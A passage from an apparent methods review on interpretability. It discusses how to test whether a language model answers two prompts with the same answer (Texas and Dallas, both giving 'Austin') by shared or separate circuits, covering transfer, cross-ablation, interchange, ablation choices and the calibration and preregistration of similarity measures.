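The edit can also have a partial effect. Suppose the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" is 4 on both prompts and −4 on the donor. If the edit lowers this difference to −4 on the Texas prompt and to 1 on the Dallas prompt, it has produced the full shift to the donor's value on the Texas prompt but only 3/8 of that shift on the Dallas prompt. That would suggest that the Dallas answer depends partly on the state and partly on a shortcut.

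The token and layer chosen for the swap also matter. In Zahedi and colleagues' swaps, copying the hidden state at "is" changed the answer only in later layers. By then the donor's hidden state may already contain "Sacramento", which would change both answers whatever machinery the model used. The useful token to swap at is the place name ("Texas" or "Dallas"), after the model has worked out the US state and before attention has carried it to later tokens.

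The right layer to intervene on may differ between the two prompts, so the researcher should try every layer on each. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia models' predictions settled later for rare words than for common ones (at 78–90% of the network's depth, compared with 61–72%), although they found no reliable sign of different mechanisms in their tests.

Some controls are necessary too:

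- If the model answers the Oakland question from a memorised link, there may be no "California" to copy. "The capital of California is" can serve as a second donor, since it names the state.
- The Houston question should change nothing when used as a donor, because Houston is also in Texas.
- A random edit of the same length should not produce "Sacramento".

Even when the result is clean, the edit may have started a computation that the model doesn't normally use on that prompt. Zahedi and colleagues' results for cities outside the United States raised this possibility. Removing "Texas" without replacing it helps test for this. If the Dallas prompt still gives "Austin" with the same confidence, the model can reach the answer without the state.

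### Transfer, cross-ablation and interchange

The donor experiment is one of three tests that researchers can use. The other two require a circuit for each prompt.

- **Transfer:** keep only the Texas circuit and run the Dallas prompt, with corrupted activations everywhere else.
- **Cross-ablation:** remove the Texas circuit and run the Dallas prompt, with the rest of the model intact.
- **Interchange:** put an activation from a donor into both prompts and see which answers change.

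Researchers should run transfer and cross-ablation in both directions. The transfer score has the same form as Zhao's score for activation patching. It is the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and normal Dallas runs that the Texas circuit recovers by itself, so a score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole behaviour.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that this test transfers only the list of edges. All the activations come from the prompt under test and its own corrupted version, so the shared answer causes no difficulty. The corrupted prompt leads to "Sacramento", and the Texas circuit has to bring the answer back to "Austin".

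| Machinery | Transfer | Cross-ablation | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Each circuit works on both prompts | Removing either circuit breaks both prompts but spares unrelated ones | Both answers change |
| Separate | Each circuit works only on its own prompt | Removing a circuit breaks only its own prompt | Only one answer changes |
| Partly shared | One circuit works on both prompts, or each recovers part of the other's behaviour | Removing a circuit damages the other prompt, but less than its own | Both change at some sites only, or one changes less |

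If the model works out the state on the Dallas prompt and then uses the same lookup as on the Texas prompt, the two prompts share part of their machinery. The Dallas circuit should then work on the Texas prompt because it contains the lookup, but the Texas circuit should fail on the Dallas prompt because it lacks the step from Dallas to Texas. Replacing the model's representation of the state should change both answers. If the model instead uses only a memorised link from Dallas to the answer, neither circuit should work on the other prompt, and replacing the state representation should change only the Texas answer.

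### Common and rare words in a copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used transfer and interchange to check whether circuits that look different also work differently. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. They grouped words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each draw words from a single band, and a fifth samples from all four bands in proportion to word frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent sets of prompts per condition, on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

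The circuits seemed to be specialised by frequency band. In the largest model, average edge overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The difference of 0.019 is small, but its 95% confidence interval (0.008 to 0.030) excludes zero, as do the intervals for the other four models. Some transfer results also suggested specialisation. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92.1% on words from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on words from the lower ones. This gap is probably because the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the high-frequency ones.

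To see whether each band's edges mainly helped that band, the researchers started from a core of edges that all five conditions shared. They then added edges from the circuit of one condition, $b$. Let $g_{bb}$ be the resulting rise in accuracy on that condition, and $g_{bc}$ the rise on another condition $c$. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the four other conditions, divided by the rise on the edges' own condition:

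$$E_b = \frac{1}{4\,g_{bb}}\sum_{c\neq b} g_{bc}$$

A value of 1 (100%) means the edges raise accuracy on other conditions as much as on their own. The averages ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

It isn't clear which edges this test added. The paper describes them as edges found in only one condition, but the researchers probably added every edge outside the core, including edges that several conditions shared. In every model, the added edges raised accuracy on their own condition by the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper reports that edges found in at least three conditions are enough to close at least 99% of that gap in all but the smallest model. If the test did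 add all of these edges, it shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band. Those edges don't look like a stable mechanism, since only about 1% of them appeared in all three extractions and they scored 0% by themselves.

For the interchange test, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a donor prompt into a prompt with a different target. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the donor's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.004. The smallest model followed the donor's target only 47% of the time, but it often fails the task without any intervention.

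However, these figures come from each model's best layer, layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. At such a late layer, the last position may already hold the answer. The success rate there was about the same as the model's ordinary accuracy, as expected if the swap carried the answer over. So the result shows that the bands represent the answer in an interchangeable form, but not that the model finds the answer in the same way for each band.

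The researchers also tested Pythia-160M on prompts with the ten distracting words removed. Circuits for the short and long prompts had an edge overlap of 0.539 but a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. This is relevant to the Austin pair, whose prompts also differ in length. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", transfer efficiency between bands was 0.94 to 0.99. After correction for multiple tests, one of the five models performed slightly better on a circuit's own band, by 0.019.

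The study fixes the task but not the prediction, because the target differs from prompt to prompt. It also can't rule out finer differences between bands. ACDC merges token positions, so the circuits would still transfer if two bands used the same edge at different positions. The researchers didn't test whether the same edge carried different features in different bands. The smallest own-band advantage they could reliably detect was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

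### A control with two known routes

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token of the prompt, the cue, determines which of two rules the model has to follow. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it has to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training.

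In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not recall, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. This check doesn't involve circuit discovery, so it provides independent evidence that the two rules depend on different components.

The circuits in these six models differed by rule, which is the difference the tests should detect. Repeated extractions for the same rule had an edge overlap of 0.789. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

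This shows that the method can detect separate machinery, at least in four-layer models trained to have it. A pretrained model that mixes a shortcut with a two-step route would be a harder case. The control also doesn't hold the prediction fixed, because the two cues require different answers.

A matched version should be possible, using prompts where the token after the query's earlier occurrence is also the query's partner in the memorised table. Both cues would then lead to the same answer by different routes. Replacing that following token with a different one from a donor should change the answer only under the copying cue. In the original task the memorised answer never appears in the prompt, so the models would probably need to be trained on such prompts.

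### Removing another task's circuit

Cross-ablation can suggest shared machinery between tasks that have little in common. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, name completion and general-knowledge questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

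They then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for six tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac15\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For example, if removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowered it by 59, the gap would be 1 point. The average gap was only 0.7 points for circuits found with EAP-IG, and 5.4 points for circuits found with relevance patching (RelP), a similar method that replaces the gradient with a different attribution signal. So removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

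This is mainly because the circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP blocks. If the model fails on the Dallas prompt when the Texas circuit is removed, that may only mean that it needs those blocks for almost any prompt. A study of the Austin pair should therefore also remove the Texas circuit while running an unrelated prompt, such as "The opposite of hot is". The result is evidence of shared machinery only if performance drops much less on the unrelated prompt. Li and Subramani also removed random components, matched to the circuit in number and type, to estimate how much damage any removal of that size would do.

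When the circuits consisted of individual neurons in the MLP blocks, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP. But these circuits varied a lot between examples of the same task. Under EAP-IG, a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in a single example's circuit were also in the task's circuit, compared with 88.6% for components. Two questions about capitals could therefore have mostly different neuron circuits even if the model answered both by the same steps. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits. So cross-ablation is more likely to suggest shared machinery when the units are components, and separate machinery when they are neurons or features.

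Splitting the two circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then removing each part separately, can make cross-ablation more specific. For the Austin pair, removing the part found only in the Dallas circuit should damage the prediction on the Dallas prompt but not on the Texas prompt. When Li and Subramani tried this with component circuits, removing a task's exclusive part usually hurt that task no more than it hurt others. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

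The extraction method can affect the circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. This is another reason to use the same method for both prompts.

### When overlap and transfer disagree

In the copying experiment, overlap differed slightly between the frequency bands, while transfer was almost the same. Transfer can also differ where overlap barely does. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks that depend on the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, with tasks that use language for something else, such as naming capitals. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's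 behaviour.

| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median edge overlap | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Median transfer score | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The transfer scores distinguish the groups, but the overlaps hardly do. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a group separate from all the functional ones, which didn't happen when the tasks were clustered by overlap. The transfer scores are still low, though. A score of 0.11 means a circuit recovers only about a ninth of the behaviour on the other task, so two formal tasks may still use mostly separate machinery.

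Overlap and transfer can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. Suppose the Texas and Dallas circuits have 100 edges each and share 10, for an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 edges carry nearly all the information that leads to "Austin", each circuit could still work well on the other prompt. Hanna and colleagues regard transfer as a valid measure of similarity because capturing the most important parts of a circuit should raise the score most.

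A high transfer score may partly reflect a circuit's size, since several of the largest circuits in this study were also the best at performing other tasks. A circuit can also score highly by omitting components that work against the answer. For instance, if some heads lower the logit of "Austin" on the Dallas prompt and the Texas circuit leaves them out, it could score highly despite missing part of how the model handles that prompt.

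Kisako and colleagues compared how a prompt's wording and the ability it requires affect a model's circuits. Across five models, they found similar circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words. The circuit differed when the model had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it. Circuits for parsing sentences and for parsing arithmetic expressions were also largely separate, even though the researchers had chosen expressions structured like the sentences. They conclude that what the model has to do affects its circuits more than vocabulary does.

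The comparison of digits and words resembles a prediction-matched pair, but the answers "5" and "five" are different tokens. The comparison suggests that rewording a prompt doesn't have to change the circuit much, which supports using reworded prompts as a baseline.

Some of Kisako and colleagues' analyses divide each transfer score by the score of the target task's own circuit. This is reasonable if that circuit works well. But if the Dallas circuit scored 0.20 on the Dallas prompt and the Texas circuit scored 0.15 on the same prompt, the ratio would be 0.75 even though neither circuit explains much. Kisako and colleagues warn that small values can inflate the result and advise reading the original scores as well.

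In the copying experiment, some circuits performed similarly on their own condition and on the others because they failed on both. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to extract circuits as small as ACDC's in the largest model, the circuits had 2% accuracy on their own condition and 5% on the others. With five times as many edges, the circuits reached 60% and 58%, which is better evidence that they transfer. A researcher should therefore check that each circuit works on its own prompt before testing it on the other.

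### Transfer between variants of one task

The overlap between two circuits may reveal little about the direction of transfer. In Rai and colleagues' experiments with variants of a task, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. Overlap therefore couldn't distinguish two circuits that do the same job from two where only one can replace the other.

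Most of their pairs transferred in only one direction. One circuit may contain everything in the other plus an extra step, as we would expect for the Dallas and Texas prompts, or the two may be distinct mechanisms that partly overlap. Removing only the edges exclusive to the larger circuit would help distinguish these explanations. If the larger circuit is the smaller one plus a step, the model should then fail only on the prompt that needs the step.

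Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the drop in the transfer score exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling each variant's test prompts. A single pair of prompts has no test set to resample, so the nearest equivalent is to run both circuits on several rewordings of each prompt and measure how much their scores vary.

A circuit can also work on two prompts because it contains a separate mechanism for each. In one experiment, Rai and colleagues extracted circuits in Llama-3.1-8B from addition problems, from questions about which object is in which box, and from an equal mixture of the two:

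| Circuit extracted from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and boxes circuits failed on each other's task, but the mixture circuit worked on both. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. The mixture circuit had apparently combined two mechanisms.

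The same could happen with capitals. Suppose a researcher extracts a "Dallas" circuit from questions about 100 Texas towns, and the model answers some through a shortcut and others through the state. The circuit may contain both routes and transfer to almost any question about a capital. Extracting a circuit from the Dallas prompt alone avoids mixing routes from different towns, but the model may use both routes on that one prompt, so some ambiguity remains.

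### What replaces the removed activations

Transfer and cross-ablation both replace an activation, and the choice of replacement can change the result. If the replacement comes from the Oakland question, the part of the model that represents the request for a capital is not counted as shared machinery. Setting that part to zero would break both answers, so it would count as shared under zero ablation.

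Zero ablation is better for finding every component that both prompts need, while replacing activations with ones from a similar question is better for finding the components that distinguish Texas from California. Replacing activations in the Dallas run with ones from the Texas run would be a mistake, because the Texas activations already lead to "Austin" and the model could still answer "Austin" even if the replaced activations were important.

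Hanna and colleagues note that zero ablation can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the component's function, because activations are seldom zero in normal use. Replacing activations with their mean over many prompts is less disruptive, but that mean can still be unlike any activation the model normally produces. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

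In the copying experiment, the choice mattered more. These are the transfer efficiencies that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for two of their models:

| Replacement | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| Zero | 99.8% | Undefined |
| Mean | 96.3% | 65.7% |

The 65.7% alone is not enough to conclude that the largest model uses partly separate circuits for common and rare words. Mean ablation left the model performing poorly, and the added edges raised accuracy by only 0.141 on their own condition and 0.093 on the others. The difference between these gains wasn't statistically significant. With zero ablation, the edges raised accuracy by 0.004 on their own condition, which is too little for a meaningful ratio.

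When the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, the added edges gave their own condition a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the replacement method, because it disappeared with zero ablation. Their argument is fairly convincing for Pythia-160M, where the edges still raised accuracy by 0.127 both on their own condition and on the others. It is weak for the three larger models, where accuracy with zero ablation was close to chance, so an advantage could hardly have shown up. In the smallest model, adding the edges lowered accuracy.

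### Edges or whole components

Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that a search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge from any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. For example, if the Texas circuit includes an edge from one MLP block to head 3, source-level evaluation also keeps that block's edge to head 7, even if the search discarded it. If the model needs head 7 for the Dallas prompt, the Texas circuit will appear to work on that prompt only because of an edge that isn't in the circuit.

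Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the core that all five conditions share. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The increase from edge level to source level was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

Source-level evaluation therefore makes transfer more likely to succeed. It probably also makes cross-ablation more damaging to the other prompt, because removing a whole component removes all its functions. Both errors make the machinery look more shared than it is. Li and Subramani removed whole heads and MLP blocks, which may partly explain why their component circuits seemed so unspecific. For the Austin pair, edge-level results should be the main evidence.

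### Backup pathways

Backup pathways tend to cause the opposite error in cross-ablation, making shared machinery look separate. If two heads form an OR gate, a search might keep head 1 in the Texas circuit and head 2 in the Dallas circuit, although each head supplies "Texas" on both prompts. Removing head 1 then leaves the Dallas answer unchanged because head 2 still supplies "Texas". But removing only head 2, which is in the Dallas circuit, wouldn't change the answer either.

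Cross-ablation can therefore provide evidence of separate machinery only if removing a prompt's own circuit breaks the model's prediction on that prompt. When it doesn't, the researcher can remove both circuits together. In this example, removing both heads would break both predictions. A transfer test handles this case better. If the researcher keeps only head 1 and corrupts head 2, the Dallas prompt still receives "Texas", correctly showing that the heads can do the same job.

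Backups can also hide the effect of a donor. If the researcher replaces "Texas" with "California" only in the output of head 1, head 2 still supplies "Texas", and the answer may remain "Austin". Replacing it at the place name, before either head reads from it, changes what both heads carry.

Heads that become active only after damage are harder to deal with. The model might normally use the Texas circuit on the Dallas prompt but make the same prediction without it because other heads take over. To prevent this, the researcher can hold the remaining heads at their outputs from the normal run while removing the circuit. This also blocks any normal effect the circuit has through those heads, so it can underestimate how much the prediction depends on the circuit. Comparing the removal with and without the other heads held fixed shows how much of the result comes from their response.

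## Choosing the measures in advance and reporting them all

Every comparison of the Austin prompts involves choices that the research question doesn't determine. In a model with 32 layers, a researcher who measures the distance between the prompts has to choose a layer, a token position (the last token, the place name or an average over the whole prompt) and a distance measure. With four distance measures to choose from, that gives 32 × 3 × 4 = 384 possible analyses, before any choice of feature dictionary or circuit-finding method. Some may make the prompts look very different and others may make them look alike, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results could reach either conclusion.

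### The cost of choosing afterwards

Suppose the researcher compares the Austin pair with 19 pairs that differ only in wording. If the Austin pair is no different in kind from a rewording, each of the 20 pairs is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the Austin pair will come first 5% of the time. That gives a test at the 5% level, even for a single pair. But if the researcher tries eight independent measures and reports any that puts the Austin pair first, the chance of at least one false finding is

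$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.34$$

Real measures aren't independent, because they use the same activations. If the eight measures were exact copies, the chance of at least one false finding would stay at 5%. If they formed two independent groups of four copies, it would be 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. It could reach 40% if no two measures ever gave a false finding together. The average number of false findings would be about 19 for all 384 analyses, whatever the correlations between measures.

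The problem can arise even with a single test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish between trying many tests and running one test that would have been different if the data had been different. For example, a researcher might plot the distances at layers 12 and 20, notice that the Austin pair stands out more at layer 20, and test only that layer. Either choice is easy to justify, since facts might be looked up in the middle layers or answers might form in the late ones. If the two layers were independent, the false-positive rate would be about 10%. Gelman and Loken stress that researchers do this in good faith, because each choice seems obvious once they have seen the data.

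Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, had to make a choice of this kind. They wanted to find the layer of Gemma-3-27B that best separates descriptions of three groups of depression symptoms. No standard distance exists for comparing the residual streams of texts with different lengths, so they tried four, each with raw activations and with activations scaled to length 1. Across 63 layers (counting the embeddings), that makes 504 analyses. For each combination, they took the layer with the highest ratio of variation between groups to variation within groups, considering only layers where the groups had a similar spread:

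| Distance | Best layer, raw | Best layer, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between averages | 36 | 40 |
| Euclidean distance between averages | 21 | 35 |
| Earth mover's distance | 21 | 35 |
| Energy distance | 21 | 35 |

The researchers chose layer 21 after seeing these results. Three raw distances all gave that layer, it had the highest ratio (6.91), and the test for unequal spread was far from significant there. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the same three distances all gave layer 35 after scaling. The resulting layer therefore depended more on whether the researchers scaled the activations than on which of the three distances they used.

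The p-value of 0.0002 for Euclidean distance at layer 21 applies only to that one analysis. Multiplying it by 504, the simplest correction, gives 0.10. This correction is too strict, since neighbouring layers give similar results, but searching through many analyses still clearly weakens the evidence.

Zhu and colleagues reported all eight combinations and tested layer 21 on new text. Passages about each symptom group had the highest median score on that group's direction. So layer 21 is probably usable, but the test doesn't show that layer 35 would have done worse.

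### Two measures with opposite results

The choice of measure can reverse the sign of a result. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) compared Python, Java, JavaScript and Go solutions to each of 164 programming problems. They calculated "Python proximity", a program's similarity to the Python solution minus its average similarity to the solutions in the remaining languages. They then estimated how Python proximity depends on the length ratio, meaning the shortest solution's token count divided by the longest's.

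In CodeLlama-7B, the standardised effect of the length ratio on Python proximity was +0.86 with pooled cosine, which averages the states over all tokens and takes the cosine similarity of the averages. The effect was −0.37 with CKA and +0.51 with the RV coefficient. So a researcher using pooled cosine would report that Python proximity rises as the programs become more equal in length, and one using CKA would report that it falls.

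Pooled cosine depends on length because the states of different tokens tend to share a common direction. Mitra and Kumar write each token's state as a shared vector μ plus a part specific to that token. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the specific part by a factor of about √n. The averages for two long texts therefore both lie close to μ, and so close to each other, even if the texts have nothing in common. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

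$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

where ρ is the squared length of a typical specific part divided by the squared length of μ. If ρ is 2, two unrelated five-token prompts have an expected similarity of 0.71, while two unrelated eight-token prompts have 0.80. The Texas and Dallas prompts have five and eight words, so this matters for them too.

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of real text. But Mitra and Kumar found the same kind of dependence on length in Mistral-7B, where the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in pooled cosine for English–French sentence pairs and 33% for English–German pairs.

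Their interpretation of the programming result is less convincing. They argue that pooled cosine makes Python look unusually close to the other languages because its programs are short, but by their formula a shorter program should have a lower similarity to everything. We also can't infer from the effect of length how close Python is on average. The study does show that two common measures can give opposite directions for the same effect, though only in one model.

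Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA or the RV coefficient as the default whenever lengths vary. However, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found that CKA did badly at a related task. Holmström and colleagues used four measures to estimate how similarly 21 models represent different languages. They trained each model on tasks in English and tested it on the same tasks in other languages. CKA had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the models' performance. Interlingual local overlap, which checks whether a token's nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, had a correlation of 0.90. It was the only one of the four whose correlation held after controlling for model size, model family and the choice of task.

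Holmström and colleagues recommend local overlap as the primary measure, along with checks on how narrow a range of directions the states occupy. They picked it from four candidates using these same 21 models, so 0.90 may be somewhat optimistic. They also don't treat performance in other languages as the true amount of sharing, since it also depends on factors such as how much of each language was in the training data.

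### Calibrating a score against chance

CKA can also be high when two sets of states have nothing to do with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its baseline rises with the number of coordinates, $d$, relative to the number of inputs, $n$. For independent random vectors, linear CKA comes to about

$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With one prompt for each of the 50 US states and the 2,560 coordinates of Gemma-3-4B, the baseline CKA for random vectors is 0.98. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their baseline should be lower, but it could still be far from zero. The baseline rises with fewer inputs. Mitra and Kumar computed CKA on the tokens that two texts had in common, sometimes as few as three. For three random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the baseline is 0.999, so their average score of 0.9997 for English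 and French is much weaker evidence of shared representations than it appears.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the baseline as follows:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle one set so that the pairs no longer correspond, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times (they used 200 shuffles).
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
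4. Report the calibrated score, $\max\big(0, (s-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$.

If the raw score is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.98, the calibrated score is 0.5. A raw score of 0.97 would become 0.

The same method can correct for choosing the highest of many scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to be higher for deeper models because there are more pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat all the comparisons after each shuffle and compare the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle. In their simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

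Researchers applied calibration to the claim that vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, but the correlation for a measure that compares nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The evidence for convergence therefore depends on which kind of similarity researchers measure.

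A single pair of prompts, like the Austin pair, can't be shuffled. With pairs for all 50 states, shuffling would show whether the two types of prompt correspond at all. But they could correspond just because the model represents Texas on both Texas prompts and California on both California prompts. That would be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show that the model finds the capital in the same way on both types of prompt.

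But researchers can still repeat the search for the rewordings. If they report the largest distance between the Austin prompts over 32 layers, they should also find the largest distance over 32 layers for each of the 19 rewordings. If the Austin pair is no different from a rewording, it then has a 5% chance of having the largest of the 20 distances, despite the search.

### Choosing what to compare

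Calibration doesn't help with the choice of prompts, which the researcher makes before computing any score. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, argue that choices of this kind matter more than the measure. They studied 27 representations of speech, including some from trained models, some from untrained models and some made of simple spectral features. For each, they checked how well the distances between vowels matched the vowels' acoustic positions, which they could measure without the models. Three measures, including CKA, gave nearly the same ranking of the 27 representations, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

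Trained models had an advantage of about 0.05 over spectral features, but the choice of vowels strongly affected the estimate. Two analysts who each picked five English vowels at random would get estimates that differed by 0.146 on average. Going from five vowels to 28 changed the advantage by only 0.005.

The evidence supports their argument for the size of the advantage, but less clearly for the order of the representations. Without the untrained and other control models, the orders from two random sets of 14 English vowels correlated at 0.84, while the orders from two of the similarity measures correlated at only 0.64. The choice of vowels changed the order more than the choice of measure only when the sets were very small, as with five vowels, where the correlation was 0.31.

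Researchers studying capitals make similar choices when they pick cities, rewordings and corrupted prompts. Five famous cities, for example, could give a different result from five obscure ones. Researchers should list every prompt they used and explain how they chose them.

### Agreement between methods

The idea of using several measures comes largely from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) wrote that researchers typically validate a test by showing that it agrees with independent measures of the same thing, but that a test can also fail by agreeing too closely with tests of something else. They therefore proposed measuring two or more traits, each by two or more methods, and looking at all the correlations together.

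For the capitals, one "trait" would be how much the features or circuits differ, and another how much the wording differs. Suppose that, across 50 pairs of prompts, feature overlap has a correlation of 0.3 with circuit transfer and 0.8 with the similarity of the wording. Feature overlap would then mainly measure wording, even though it agrees somewhat with circuit transfer.

Agreement between methods adds little evidence if the methods are nearly the same. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well several measures separate known families of vision models. Representational similarity analysis scored 3.95 and linear CKA scored 3.91, where a higher score means a clearer separation. They note that, with suitable centring, the two are mathematically equivalent. If both showed a difference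 between two sets of prompts, the second result would add little to the first. Agreement between feature overlap and interchange interventions is more informative because they fail for more varied reasons.

Two later methods deal with many possible analyses by running all the reasonable ones. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen and colleagues proposed repeating an analysis for every reasonable combination of data-processing choices and reporting all the results. In *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) sort the results by size and plot them above a chart of the choices behind each one. They also test whether the results as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect.

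For the Austin pair, a researcher could run all 384 analyses and, in each, rank the pair's distance among those of the 19 rewordings. The researcher could then take the median of the pair's ranks and compare it with the same median for each rewording to see how unusual it is. If the Austin pair has the highest median of the 20, the p-value is 0.05. The plot may also help identify the cause of a difference. For example, if the pair stands out only when the researcher averages over all tokens, prompt length is a likely explanation.

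The share of analyses that show a difference isn't the probability that the prompts use different features or circuits. If 300 of 384 analyses put the Austin pair first, adding a hundred variants of cosine distance could change that share without adding much evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore ask researchers to leave out redundant analyses.

### A procedure for the Austin pair

A study could put all of this into practice in six steps:

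1. List the prompts, including the rewordings and a positive control, and state the criterion and tolerance for matching predictions.
2. Fix every instrument completely, including its layer, token position, normalisation, threshold and baseline.
3. Run each instrument on the rewordings to get its noise floor and on the positive control to see whether it detects a known difference.
4. Name one primary measure, which will decide the main conclusion.
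5. Write down how to interpret each likely pattern of agreement and disagreement.
6. Run all the instruments on the Austin pair and report every result, including any that are undefined.

Bayat Makou and colleagues could train small models to follow two known routes, but a researcher studying an existing model has to find a positive control among its prompts. One candidate is "Rome Austin Lima Rome", which a model might continue with "Austin" by copying what followed the first "Rome". Comparing it with "The capital of Texas is" should reveal different mechanisms, although the researcher would have to confirm that the model copies the answer and that the predictions match. This difference is also probably much larger than the one between a shortcut and a two-step route, so a measure could detect it and still miss the difference in the Austin pair.

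An interchange intervention that replaces Texas with California on both prompts is a reasonable primary measure, because it tests what each answer depends on. The numbers in this table are invented, and a higher value always means a larger difference:

| Measure | Largest value among rewordings | Positive control | Austin pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the prompts in the effect of replacing the state (primary) | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.35 | Partial difference |
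| Share of the behaviour on the Dallas prompt that the Texas circuit fails to recover | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Partial difference |
| Share of the behaviour on the Texas prompt that the Dallas circuit fails to recover | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.10 | No difference detected |
| 1 minus the effect-weighted feature overlap at the place name | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.62 | Partial difference |
| Relative distance at "is", layer 16 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.48 | Excluded |

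In this example, replacing the state has less effect on the Dallas prompt, which suggests a partial shortcut. The Dallas circuit works on the Texas prompt, but the Texas circuit recovers less than half of the behaviour on the Dallas prompt. The researcher would conclude that the two prompts share part of their machinery. Reporting only the Dallas circuit's result on the Texas prompt would have suggested that the machinery was the same, while reporting only the distance would have suggested a clear difference, even though the distance was lower for the positive control than for some rewordings.

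Other results would need other interpretations, which the researcher should also write down beforehand:

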